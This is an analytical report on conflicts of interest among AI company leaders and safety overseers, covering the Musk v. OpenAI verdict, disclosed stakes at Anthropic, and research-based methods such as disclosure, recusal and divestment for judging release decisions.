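On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late. On the verdict form, which Chakraborty describes in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they ticked "yes" to question 1, whether the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust claim, and to question 3, whether it barred the unjust enrichment claim. The form's instructions were then to skip the remaining questions, including whether Altman and Brockman were liable and whether Musk's own misconduct should defeat his claims.

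*Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, by Finet, gives the time limits as three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, The American Bazaar reported. Musk said he did not realise that OpenAI was operating as a business until later in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to earlier signs, such as the for-profit arm it created in 2019 and Musk's 2020 post calling a licence for Microsoft "the opposite of open". The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and said substantial evidence supported it.

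The verdict provides almost no evidence about the founders' motives. Jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and they could have given the same answer whether or not Altman and Brockman were sincere. Both sides have claimed more than that. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The Decoder (2026) quotes Musk as writing that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo was more accurate in saying that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. Musk announced an appeal, but even if he wins on the time limits, a court would still have to decide whether there was a breach.

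### Musk's own record

Musk presented himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. His lawyers wrote in a court filing that in 2017 he had insisted OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the call notes that OpenAI published, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic but also a company. He added that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". By leaving out the transition, his lawyers quoted him selectively on a point central to his account of himself.

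Altman testified that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children after his death. Altman was defending himself, so his word alone is weak evidence. Musk's later conduct fits part of the accusation. In 2025 he led investors who tried to buy the non-profit's assets for $97 billion, and he now develops AI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* recounts testimony that Musk called a young safety researcher at OpenAI a "jackass" for warning him that a race to build powerful AI could be unsafe.

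Before the trial, Musk told the court that he would not seek an award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). He had valued the defendants' gains at up to $134 billion, so the pledge is good evidence that he was not suing for the damages. But OpenAI had accused him of trying to sabotage a competitor, and the pledge is no evidence against that, because someone with that motive might also have been willing to give up the money. The suit also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which could have helped xAI even if Musk received no money.

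None of this shows that Musk was wrong about OpenAI. A competitor may have a selfish reason for making an accurate complaint.

### Accepting equity and admitting the conflict

People inside AI companies sometimes describe their own conflicts of interest more openly than anyone did at the trial. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems might seek power over people. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important role in that. He thought the company was probably good for the world, but was less sure than he would like.

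In the comments, Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting equity. Scholl thought that someone in such a job should, as a basic precaution, make sure they would not lose huge sums if they concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith had already written that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

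Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. He wrote that equity could bias his judgement and that, even if his judgement was sound, it could make the best choice for him differ from the best choice for the world. He thought refusing the equity would do a lot to solve the problem, but he planned to accept it for now, keep thinking about it, and perhaps give it up later. He was accepting it partly because he could donate the money. He also gave personal reasons, including security, career freedom, paying for his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children.

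This reply is more informative than a claim that he wanted the money only for charity. Someone trying to look good would have little reason to list his personal motives, so we can be fairly confident that they were among his reasons. Carlsmith admitted to having a stake but did not say that it had biased any decision. Neither he nor his readers could yet know whether it would, because he had not started the job. Admitting the stake also doesn't reduce it, since an evaluator who says he wants the money for his family has as much to lose from an unfavourable verdict as one who keeps quiet about it.

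His post makes it easier to check him later, because he said in advance what he would do. He had agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish about his work there, but could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he could not write as much as he wanted, he would treat this as a strong reason to leave. If he came to think that joining was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and go. A reader could compare these statements with what he publishes over the next few years. But if he stays, the job may be going well, or he may have changed his standards without noticing. Notes from before he joined would help to distinguish the two, and his earlier essays on AI risk give him and his critics an unusually full record of what he used to think.

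Another Anthropic employee replied to Scholl that equity hardly affected their decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. They also argued that their own shares added little to the good Anthropic's success could do, because colleagues would donate far larger sums to similar causes.

The last argument is partly right, but it shows that an employee can have a second stake, in the value of colleagues' pledges. Suppose the employee's shares are worth $4 million, with half pledged to charity, and colleagues have pledged shares worth $4 billion to causes the employee supports. If a release raises the share price by 10 per cent, those causes gain $400 million from colleagues' pledges and $0.2 million from the employee's, and the employee personally gains up to $0.2 million. Giving up the shares would hardly change the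 charitable incentive to favour the release, because the employee's own pledge is only about 0.05 per cent of the total. Someone who cares deeply about those causes might find the $400 million more tempting than personal wealth.

The employee also said they could not recall ever thinking about their equity when they argued internally for something that would cost Anthropic money. Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, as the negotiating agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were not fully aware of the effect of their roles. The employee agreed that this was a reasonable worry for outsiders but still thought their own belief was justified. They suggested that their friends, job and social surroundings biased them far more than money did. If the employee has argued for commercially costly decisions, that is better evidence than their memory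 of what they were thinking at the time, and colleagues who attended the meetings could confirm it.

### A conflict through marriage

Some stakes, such as family ties, can't be sold or given away. Holden Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy in 2017 when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and he took a seat on OpenAI's board. The published account of the grant disclosed that he lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic, where Dario became chief executive and Daniela president. In later writing on AI policy, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both companies through her. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

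Others can verify a disclosure of this kind, which they can't easily do with a claim of impartiality. Readers can learn from it in which direction to expect a bias, but not how strong the bias is. Karnofsky argues that AI companies should promise certain precautions if their models reach dangerous capabilities, and his argument might be sound regardless of whom he married. Readers can examine it and ask whether his household would lose more under the alternatives he rejects, such as an immediate halt to development.

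A disclosed conflict may still be too large for some roles. Anthropic's current rule against outside reviewers who have a partner at the company would have excluded Karnofsky from that role before he worked there, whether or not he believed he could be fair.

### Anthropic's changed commitments

Critics have published a detailed case that Anthropic has departed from its commitments, and Carlsmith went through the main charges in a long footnote to his post. He had a reason to be lenient, since he was about to join the company, but he conceded several points.

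One charge is that Anthropic led early investors to believe it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and later released some of the most capable models in the world. Carlsmith found some evidence that investors had this impression, and said making and breaking such a promise would count against the company. But he thought Anthropic had taken costly steps to hold back in its early years, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine. He argued that benefiting from sincere reluctance and later giving it up is different from breaking a promise.

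Carlsmith's distinction matters much more for deciding how much to blame Anthropic than for predicting what it will do. An investor or employee who joined because of the company's stated reluctance was relying on a forecast of its behaviour, and the forecast was wrong. Even if nobody lied, people should give less weight to similar statements from the company if its reluctance has already given way under competition once.

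Another charge is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, with an exception for extreme emergencies. The 2026 version commits it to delay only under narrower conditions, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic answers that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could become more dangerous. This may be a good argument, but the company already had competitors in 2023. Since then, it could have learned how little the others would restrain themselves and how slowly governments would make rules that bind everyone. The new policy is stricter in some respects, since it requires regular risk reports.

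Critics have also pointed to smaller changes. Carlsmith mentions that Anthropic trained models before defining the "warning sign evaluations" it had promised for them. In May 2025, Anthropic also weakened its security standard against model theft, about a week before it first applied the standard to a new model. After the change, the standard no longer covered employees who had access to the models.

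A change made just before a rule takes effect looks suspicious, because that is when keeping the rule becomes a burden. But it is also when a company has to work out in detail what the rule requires, and so when it is most likely to find honest mistakes. We can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right. It would help to know whether Anthropic had said beforehand what evidence would justify a change, whether staff had raised the problem months earlier, and whether the company also tightened rules when the evidence warranted it. Carlsmith had not examined the changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable. He still concluded that voluntary policies offer limited protection, even when a company follows its own procedure for amending them.

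He was more critical of Anthropic's former secret agreements that stopped people from disparaging the company. He called them bad and said that a statement made on Anthropic's behalf had been misleading about them before its author clarified it. The company has stopped using such agreements and no longer enforces the old ones. These agreements also limit what outsiders can learn from colleagues' accounts. If former employees are not free to criticise a company, their silence is no evidence that they approve of it.

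### A delay and a promise about superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies spoke about restraint. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

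Delaying a release during a race puts a company at a disadvantage, but how much the delay reveals about motive depends on whether it would have happened anyway. Suppose a company that puts safety first would choose to delay in half of such situations, and one that puts growth first would do so in a tenth of them. The delay then has a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose there is also a 40 per cent chance that ordinary problems, such as late chips or unfinished code, would force a delay whatever the company's motive. The chance of a delay becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 per cent, for the first company and 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46 per cent, for the second, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which calculation is closer to the truth, but documents from the time could show whether the hardware and code were ready in November.

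Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement on human control. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that the limits rise as safeguards and human capabilities improve. They also wrote in the statement that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

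Altman and Brockman are reporting what they value and predicting what they would do. Both may be sincere, but the promise requires them to stop only if they conclude that going ahead would surrender control. If they always judge their safeguards good enough, they will never have to choose between control and superintelligence, and nobody will find out which they prefer. Their stakes could affect this judgement without making them value human control any less. Altman made a similar commitment in September, saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

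The promise would be easier to test if OpenAI set a specific limit well before any of its models came near it. The most revealing case would be if OpenAI reached the limit first, could not show that its safeguards were adequate, and knew that a competitor had refused to stop. Stopping then, at great expense, would be strong evidence for the promise, while raising the limit soon after a competitor's release and without new safety results would be strong evidence against it. Raising the limit after outsiders had confirmed that the safeguards worked would be consistent with the promise, since Altman and Brockman said from the start that the limits could rise.

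OpenAI's support for shared limits would be weaker evidence about its motives, because it could expect other developers to reject the limits, or expect the limits to slow competitors more than itself. Supporting a law that lets an independent body enforce the limits against OpenAI would be more convincing, especially if OpenAI kept supporting the law after the body began ruling against it.

### Sincere employees in an irresponsible company

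Much of the public argument about AI companies is over whether their leaders and staff are sincere. But hiring, promotion and the division of work can lead a company to take risks that most of its employees would reject, even if every one of them honestly puts safety first.

Suppose that half of 200 sincere researchers would release a borderline model and half would hold it back. People who think a company's work is dangerous are less likely to join it, so suppose that 40 of those who favour release join and 20 of the others do. The company then promotes people whose projects succeed. Those who favour release finish more projects, so suppose that half of them are promoted and a quarter of the others are. Of the 25 people who now make decisions, 20 (80 per cent) favour release, though nobody has lied, changed their mind or taken a bribe. Someone who interviewed all 25 would find them sincere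 and might not realise that the original 200 were evenly split.

Dividing the work can have a similar effect without any difference of opinion. Suppose that ten teams each approve their own part of a release if it adds no more than a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident. If every part carries exactly that risk and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

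Each team can keep to a strict standard while the risks from all the teams add up to 10 per cent, which perhaps no employee would have accepted if asked. The company can avoid this only if somebody is responsible for the total. Reports can also lose their caveats as they pass up the company. A tester writes that she found no sign of a dangerous ability but did not have time to look properly, a manager reports that the tests found nothing, and a director hears that the model is safe.

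Carlsmith writes that, to a first approximation, someone who works for an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, so if the institution's effect on the world is harmful, that person's effect probably is too. He thinks there can be exceptions, and that some safety researchers at AI companies are among them. He also doubts plans that rely on Anthropic crippling itself commercially, and wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice.

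The argument has limits, because hiring can also make a company more cautious than its field if it attracts people worried about AI. Carlsmith says that a large share of the AI safety community's talent has gone to Anthropic, although he believes he is substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical person there. Sincere employees can also object, refuse certain work or resign publicly, and a company that can't easily replace them has to take notice. How much this restrains a company depends on what has happened to people who objected.

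The sincerity of a company's staff is useful evidence that the company isn't deliberately deceiving the public, but much weaker evidence that its decisions are safe. It would be more informative to know how often internal objections have delayed a release, and whether the people who raised them were later promoted or left. Outsiders can also examine the company's evidence instead of its employees' motives, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

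### The critics' stakes

Some critics of AI companies have also risked losing money by speaking out. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to consider their arguments in support of Musk's case. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he stood to lose a lot of money if the suit succeeded, which makes it unlikely that he joined for financial gain. OpenAI pointed out that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, where they might benefit from a competitor's trouble. To weigh these interests against each other, one would have to know how much each person held in each company.

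Most critics have no shares at stake, but their cause, reputation or job may depend on AI being dangerous. An organisation that raises money to prevent a disaster might have to close if the models turned out to be easy to control. Hiring and promotion can make such an organisation more extreme than its founders, just as they can make a company more willing to take risks. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggested that spending time among people who all believe the same thing may distort judgement more than equity does, and added that this applies to AI pessimists too.

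Critics also make claims about other people's motives, often with less evidence than those people have. Anyone can check the document to see whether Anthropic weakened a security standard. But a critic who says Anthropic did so to release a model on time needs evidence of that motive, such as internal messages or a pattern of similar changes. A critic who is sure of the motive from the timing alone makes the same mistake as someone who believes the company's explanation because it sounds sincere.

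## What overseers can do to know their own motives better

An overseer who wants to know her own motives has a better chance of finding out than outsiders, who can argue about them for years without reaching an answer. Suppose the safety lead suspects that her shares affect how she reads test results. She could watch her own reactions, argue against her own verdict, train herself to avoid bias or ask someone who knows her well. Researchers have tested versions of all four methods, mostly on people who had little to lose.

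### Paying attention to first reactions

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. Someone who sorts faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words is scored as preferring white people. Many psychologists assumed that these scores reflect attitudes people can't detect by introspection. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues checked this by asking people to predict their own results on five such tests, which compared white adults with Black people, Latinos, Asians, children and celebrities.

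*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies that used this procedure. In all 17, people predicted the pattern of their results better than chance. The average correlation between a person's five predictions and five results was 0.44, or 0.56 after a statistical correction. People did worse online than in the laboratory.

Much of this accuracy doesn't require introspection. When the researchers replaced each person's predictions with those of a random participant in the same study, the correlation fell only to 0.33, presumably because people in the same society tend to share preferences. People's own predictions were still better in 16 of the 17 studies. But Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (2024), object that people know a lot about such familiar groups and may have inferred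 their attitudes from that knowledge. An earlier version of the 17-study analysis appears in Goedderz's dissertation, *Tell Me Your Biases* (Gödderz, 2023).

People were also much worse at judging how their bias compared with other people's. Across participants, predictions and results on a given test had an average correlation of only 0.22. The people in Hahn's original studies predicted their own patterns well, but thought the other participants would show far more bias than they did. If the same is true of the lead, she may be able to tell that one test result relieved her more than another, but not whether a reviewer without shares would have felt less relief.

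The dissertation also includes experiments on why people are surprised when a test shows they have a racial bias. They were less surprised if they had predicted their results, or if the researchers had encouraged them to notice their reactions beforehand. Getting them to admit to bias in general terms made no difference. This suggests the lead would learn more by noticing how she reacts to a test report than by signing a statement that she may have a conflict of interest.

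However, her reactions would not show why she decided as she did. She may feel relieved that a model passed because she wanted it to be safe, and even if her relief was about money, she might have reached the same verdict with no money at stake.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) provides more direct evidence about motives, from five experiments with 2,191 people. The researchers compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two were strongly correlated, and people described their own motives more accurately than observers did. When the researchers changed people's preferences, their reports accurately reflected the change. A person relying only on old beliefs about herself would have missed it, so this supports the view that people have some current knowledge of what they want.

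The same experiments found that people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. If the lead thinks money should play no part in a safety decision, her report of her motives would be least reliable when money did play a part, which is the case she is worried about.

### Whether people can learn to introspect

In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Adam Morris (2025), who led the study of renters' choices, argues that people may overlook some of their mental processes because they are attending to something else. He compares this to a well-known experiment in which people who were busy counting basketball passes failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. He proposes that people could learn to notice the mental processes they miss.

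Many therapists and meditation teachers already assume this, but Morris calls the experimental evidence "suggestive at best". In one line of research, people received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task. Their confidence judgements improved, both in that task and in a memory task. In another, people who had a guided interview about their experience showed less choice blindness. The interviews may have helped them notice the switches, but may also have made it easier to mention switches they had already noticed.

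Even if introspection can improve, telling the lead to look inward may achieve little. Morris notes that the processes behind a judgement can last tenths or hundredths of a second, and that the lead would have to watch them while also doing her work. In guided interviews, people often need more than half an hour to describe a single moment, and at first they tend to offer theories and justifications instead. They may also avoid what they find because it is upsetting. If a decision takes weeks, there may be no single moment at which the shares affected it.

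Morris describes a way to test whether training helps people observe their own mental processes. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but usually deny that familiarity influenced them. If they reported the influence after training, they might have observed it, or they might have just learned the theory that familiarity increases liking. But the effect disappears when an item is shown repeatedly without other items in between. People who had only learned the theory would still report an influence in that case, while people who could observe the process would not. Until overseers pass a test like this, a lead's claim that meditation has taught her to notice her biases is another untested self-report.

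### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a method that relies less on introspection. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with studies that contradict their views. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The method also worked better than an appeal to fairness in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

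Telling someone to be fair does not help if she already thinks she is. If she asks how she would have judged the study had it found the opposite, she may notice that she would have accepted a small sample if she had liked the finding. Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment is closer to the lead's situation, because the participants had money at stake. Listing the weaknesses in their own case greatly reduced the gap between the two sides' predictions.

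*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) found that explaining another plausible outcome, even if it isn't the exact opposite, also made people's judgements less biased, apparently because it led them to think of further possibilities. It worked less well if the alternative seemed implausible. The lead could therefore ask how a model might realistically pass every test and still be dangerous.

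Trying too hard to correct a bias can backfire, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They had 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were not told who won gave the winning side a 48 per cent chance. Others were told who won, then estimated the chance they would have given the winner if they had not known. Their average estimate was 58 per cent, an example of hindsight bias. The average was 54 per cent among those who first listed two ways the war could have gone differently, but 68 per cent among those asked to list ten.

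The students who had to list ten found it difficult and seem to have concluded that the war could hardly have ended any other way. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire with a football game and the 2000 American presidential election. The backfire did not occur when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. If the lead struggles to think of a tenth reason to block a release, she should not take this as a sign that it is safe. Two or three good reasons would be a better target, although two were not enough to reduce hindsight bias reliably in the war experiment.

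### Learning about bias

Reading about the limits of introspection in this report may change how a lead describes herself. In Pronin and Kugler's *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), students who had read about unconscious influences showed no bias blind spot.

The students changed their opinion of themselves, but that doesn't mean they became less biased. Babcock and colleagues found that telling negotiators about the bias in their predictions did not reduce it. The lead can make better use of the lesson by examining her behaviour as she would a colleague's. For example, she can count how often she orders a second test after good results and after bad ones.

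Training programmes go further by giving people practice and feedback. In experiments that Carey Morewedge and colleagues published in 2015, a single session with an instructional video or a computer game reduced several common biases, and the games worked better than the videos. Much of the improvement remained at least two months later.

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or tested whether they applied the training in realistic situations outside it. They found only 12 papers, 11 of them on games or videos. Most reported that the games still had an effect at the later test. One game reduced the bias blind spot for at least eight weeks. At first, playing it twice worked better than playing it once, but the advantage had disappeared by the end.

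Only one of the 12 papers tested whether the training carries over to realistic situations, and it found some signs that it does. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that the training substantially improves decisions in real life. The training also targeted general habits of thought, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already believes. A lead who has learned to avoid these habits on a questionnaire may still favour a result that would make her rich.

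### Asking someone who knows her well

Friends and colleagues have seen how the lead behaves, though they can't observe her thoughts. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She compared the ratings with how the participants did on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, which people like to believe they have. Everyone judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well.

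A review by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones, also from 2010, found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did. Impartiality is a flattering trait, like intellect, so a colleague may judge it better than the lead can, though this is an extrapolation because Vazire did not test impartiality.

Motives are harder to see than behavior. In the experiments on motives, observers judged people's motives less accurately than the people themselves did, although the observers had not known them for years, as a colleague might. The lead would therefore do better to ask a colleague "How do I behave when a result threatens a release?" than "Do I care about money?" The colleague may have noticed that the lead becomes impatient in meetings about such results, or always asks the same tester for a second opinion.

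### A procedure for the safety lead

The lead could combine these methods in five steps. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on overseers of AI, and the evidence for the separate steps comes from other settings.

| Step | Support from experiments | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Write down criteria and a forecast before the results arrive | Committing to hiring criteria first removed discrimination | It also works for someone who knows that approval pays |
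| Note first reactions and every extra check | People can partly predict their own automatic reactions | Relief or disappointment is a sign of what will affect the verdict |
| Imagine the shares were in a rival company | Considering opposite results corrected bias better than an appeal to fairness | Imagining a different stake works as well, even when the real one is large |
| Have a colleague guess her motives independently | Friends judged some flattering traits better than people judged themselves | Colleagues can identify what moved a particular decision |
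| Compare the notes with later decisions | Feedback improved people's judgements of their own accuracy | She will make enough similar decisions to learn from them |

Ideally, an overseer would set her criteria for approving a model before she knew which decision would benefit her. She already knows that approval would, so the best she can do is set them before she knows which criteria would lead to approval. She should write down which tests matter most, what result on each would make her block the model, and how likely she is to approve it if the results are ambiguous. She could cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by setting pass marks that no model would miss or by using vague phrases like "no serious concerns". To guard against this, she could check whether her criteria would have blocked any earlier model that she now thinks the company should have held back.

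When the results arrive, she notes her reaction to each before discussing it, and keeps a log of the extra checks she orders. Suppose six of 12 results are reassuring and six are troubling, and she reruns one of the reassuring tests and four of the troubling ones. If she had picked five tests to rerun at random, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance that at least four were troubling, so she can conclude little from one release. If the same thing happens in three releases, for a total of 12 reruns after 18 troubling results and three after 18 reassuring ones, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

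Such a pattern would show that she treats the two kinds of result differently, but she may have good reason to. Troubling results may have surprised her more, and people reasonably check surprises. Her forecast lets her see whether she also reran troubling results that she had expected. She could still manipulate the log by ordering pointless reruns of reassuring tests to even out the numbers.

Before deciding whether to approve a release, an overseer who owns shares in the developer can ask whether she would decide the same way if her shares were in a rival that would gain from a delay. She will probably say yes, but that answer is worth little because it is just another claim that her shares don't influence her. The question is useful if it makes her reconsider the evidence. She could reread the most troubling result as if she wanted it to matter, then write down two or three reasons to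 block the release. If she only fills in "yes" on a form, she may become more confident without having reconsidered anything.

Next, she writes down what she thinks moved her, and a colleague who hasn't seen her note writes down what they think moved her. She has to write her note before hearing the colleague's view, because other people's verdicts can change what a person reports. In *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, false feedback about people's performance on a task changed how often they reported mind wandering. Similarly, a lead who hears that she "obviously wanted this release" may start to remember wanting it.

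The colleague should not hold shares or owe the lead a favour, and somebody other than the lead should choose the colleague, since she might pick a person who admires her. If the two notes disagree, the lead has something to investigate. If they agree, she and the colleague may both be right, or both may have relied on the same common theory about why safety leads approve models, as Nisbett and Wilson's readers and observers seem to have done.

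The last step is to compare the notes with what she does later. Suppose she had predicted that she would approve half of all models with ambiguous results, and her colleague had predicted 85 per cent. She then approves seven of the next eight. If each decision is independent, the probability of exactly seven approvals is

8 × 0.5⁷ × 0.5 ≈ 3%

on her forecast and

8 × 0.85⁷ × 0.15 ≈ 38%

on her colleague's. The colleague's forecast therefore fits the record about 12 times better. This doesn't show that the shares were responsible, because she may simply be more tolerant of risk than she thought. But she has learned that she is less strict than she believed, and that her colleague knows this about her better than she does.

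She can't rely on memory for this comparison. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues) reports five experiments with 3,190 people, who tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when they were paid to remember correctly. The effect occurred mainly in people who had violated their own standards of fairness. A lead who approved a model against her own criteria may similarly remember the criteria as looser, or the results as better, than they were. Dated notes that she can't edit would protect the comparison from this error, though she could still decide afterwards that a case was special and leave it out.

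### Confidence from the procedure itself

After completing all five steps, the lead may feel entitled to trust her judgement. If she then stops listening to the testers, she could be worse off than before. Some experiments suggest that people who feel objective act on their biases more readily, although the evidence is mixed. She should become more confident only if the procedure could have gone against her. If, over ten releases, it has never changed a verdict, delayed a decision or led her to hand one over to a colleague, she may be unusually impartial, but she may also be following the steps without taking them seriously.

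She also has to decide who may read the notes. If they are private, she can be candid about the share price, but she can also ignore an awkward pattern unnoticed. If her company will read them, she has a reason to write what a fair reviewer would write. She could keep her reactions to herself and give the company her criteria, forecasts and log of reruns, which others can check against the record. She could still abandon the procedure when it became inconvenient, unless the company made it binding.

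## Arranging decisions so that less depends on self-report

A company can make its safety lead's private procedure binding. It can also arrange the release decision so that less depends on whether she is impartial. It might disclose or remove her stake, give the decision to someone else, or change what the decision-makers know and when they learn it. Courts, governments and laboratories have used these methods for much longer than AI companies have.

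### Disclosure

If the lead tells the board about her shares, the board can adjust for them when it reads her recommendation. Disclosure takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the board knows how much to adjust and if disclosing the shares doesn't change what she recommends.

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly, with help from advisers who had seen it better. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the researchers disclosed it. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but this extra $3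 didn't cancel the $4 increase in the advisers' suggestions. Disclosure therefore left estimators worse off and advisers better off. The advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected a discount, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

Some later experiments were more favourable to disclosure. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest did so more often if they would otherwise have to disclose it. In experiments Sah published in 2019, disclosure made advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people sometimes follow advice more after a disclosure, even though they trust it less, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. This pressure eased when a third party made the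 disclosure or people could decide in private.

A board could use these findings by having the company secretary report the lead's shares, then discussing the lead's recommendation without her in the room. The secretary can check a share register, but has to take the lead's word about her friendships and causes. If a board has read dozens of disclosures and never asked for a second opinion because of them, the disclosures are probably not affecting its decisions.

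### Recusal

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. If the lead decides for herself whether her shares are a problem, the company is relying on her self-report again. The US Supreme Court addressed this difficulty in *Caperton v. Massey* (2009).

A West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his businesses. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused to step aside from the case and joined a three-to-two majority that overturned the award.

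The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that he should have stepped aside. The majority did not dispute that he had searched his motives and found nothing improper. They asked whether the risk of bias was too high on a "realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", and judged this from facts anyone could check, such as the size and timing of the spending. West Virginia's court then reheard the appeal without Benjamin and ruled for Massey again, by four votes to one. The award might therefore have been overturned without him the first time too, but the Supreme Court's test was about the risk of bias, not its effect on the result.

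Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the test was too vague, and listed forty questions it left open. A company can avoid some of this vagueness by setting a figure. For example, it could bar anyone from deciding on a release that would probably change their wealth by more than a month's salary. At a company that pays its staff in shares, this would exclude nearly everyone senior. Courts allow a judge to hear a case when every other judge has the same conflict, and the Supreme Court relied on this "rule of necessity" in 1980 to decide a dispute over federal judges' own pay. An AI company that made the same exception would almost never apply its rule.

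Recusal achieves little if the lead steps aside and an equally invested colleague approves the release. It therefore requires substitutes who have no shares, and they will usually know less about the model. The lead may also keep much of her influence if she chose the tests and wrote the summary that her substitute reads.

### Removing the stake

The company could instead let the lead decide but make her sell her shares, or it could pay its safety staff in cash from the start. American law forbids federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. To make compliance cheaper, it lets officials who must sell an investment postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds.

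Exchanging the lead's company shares for a diversified fund would remove most of her financial stake without making her poorer on the day of the exchange. Suppose she holds $3 million in shares and a release would raise their price by 10 per cent, a gain of $300,000. If she instead held the $3 million in a fund with 2 per cent of its money in the company, she would gain about $6,000.

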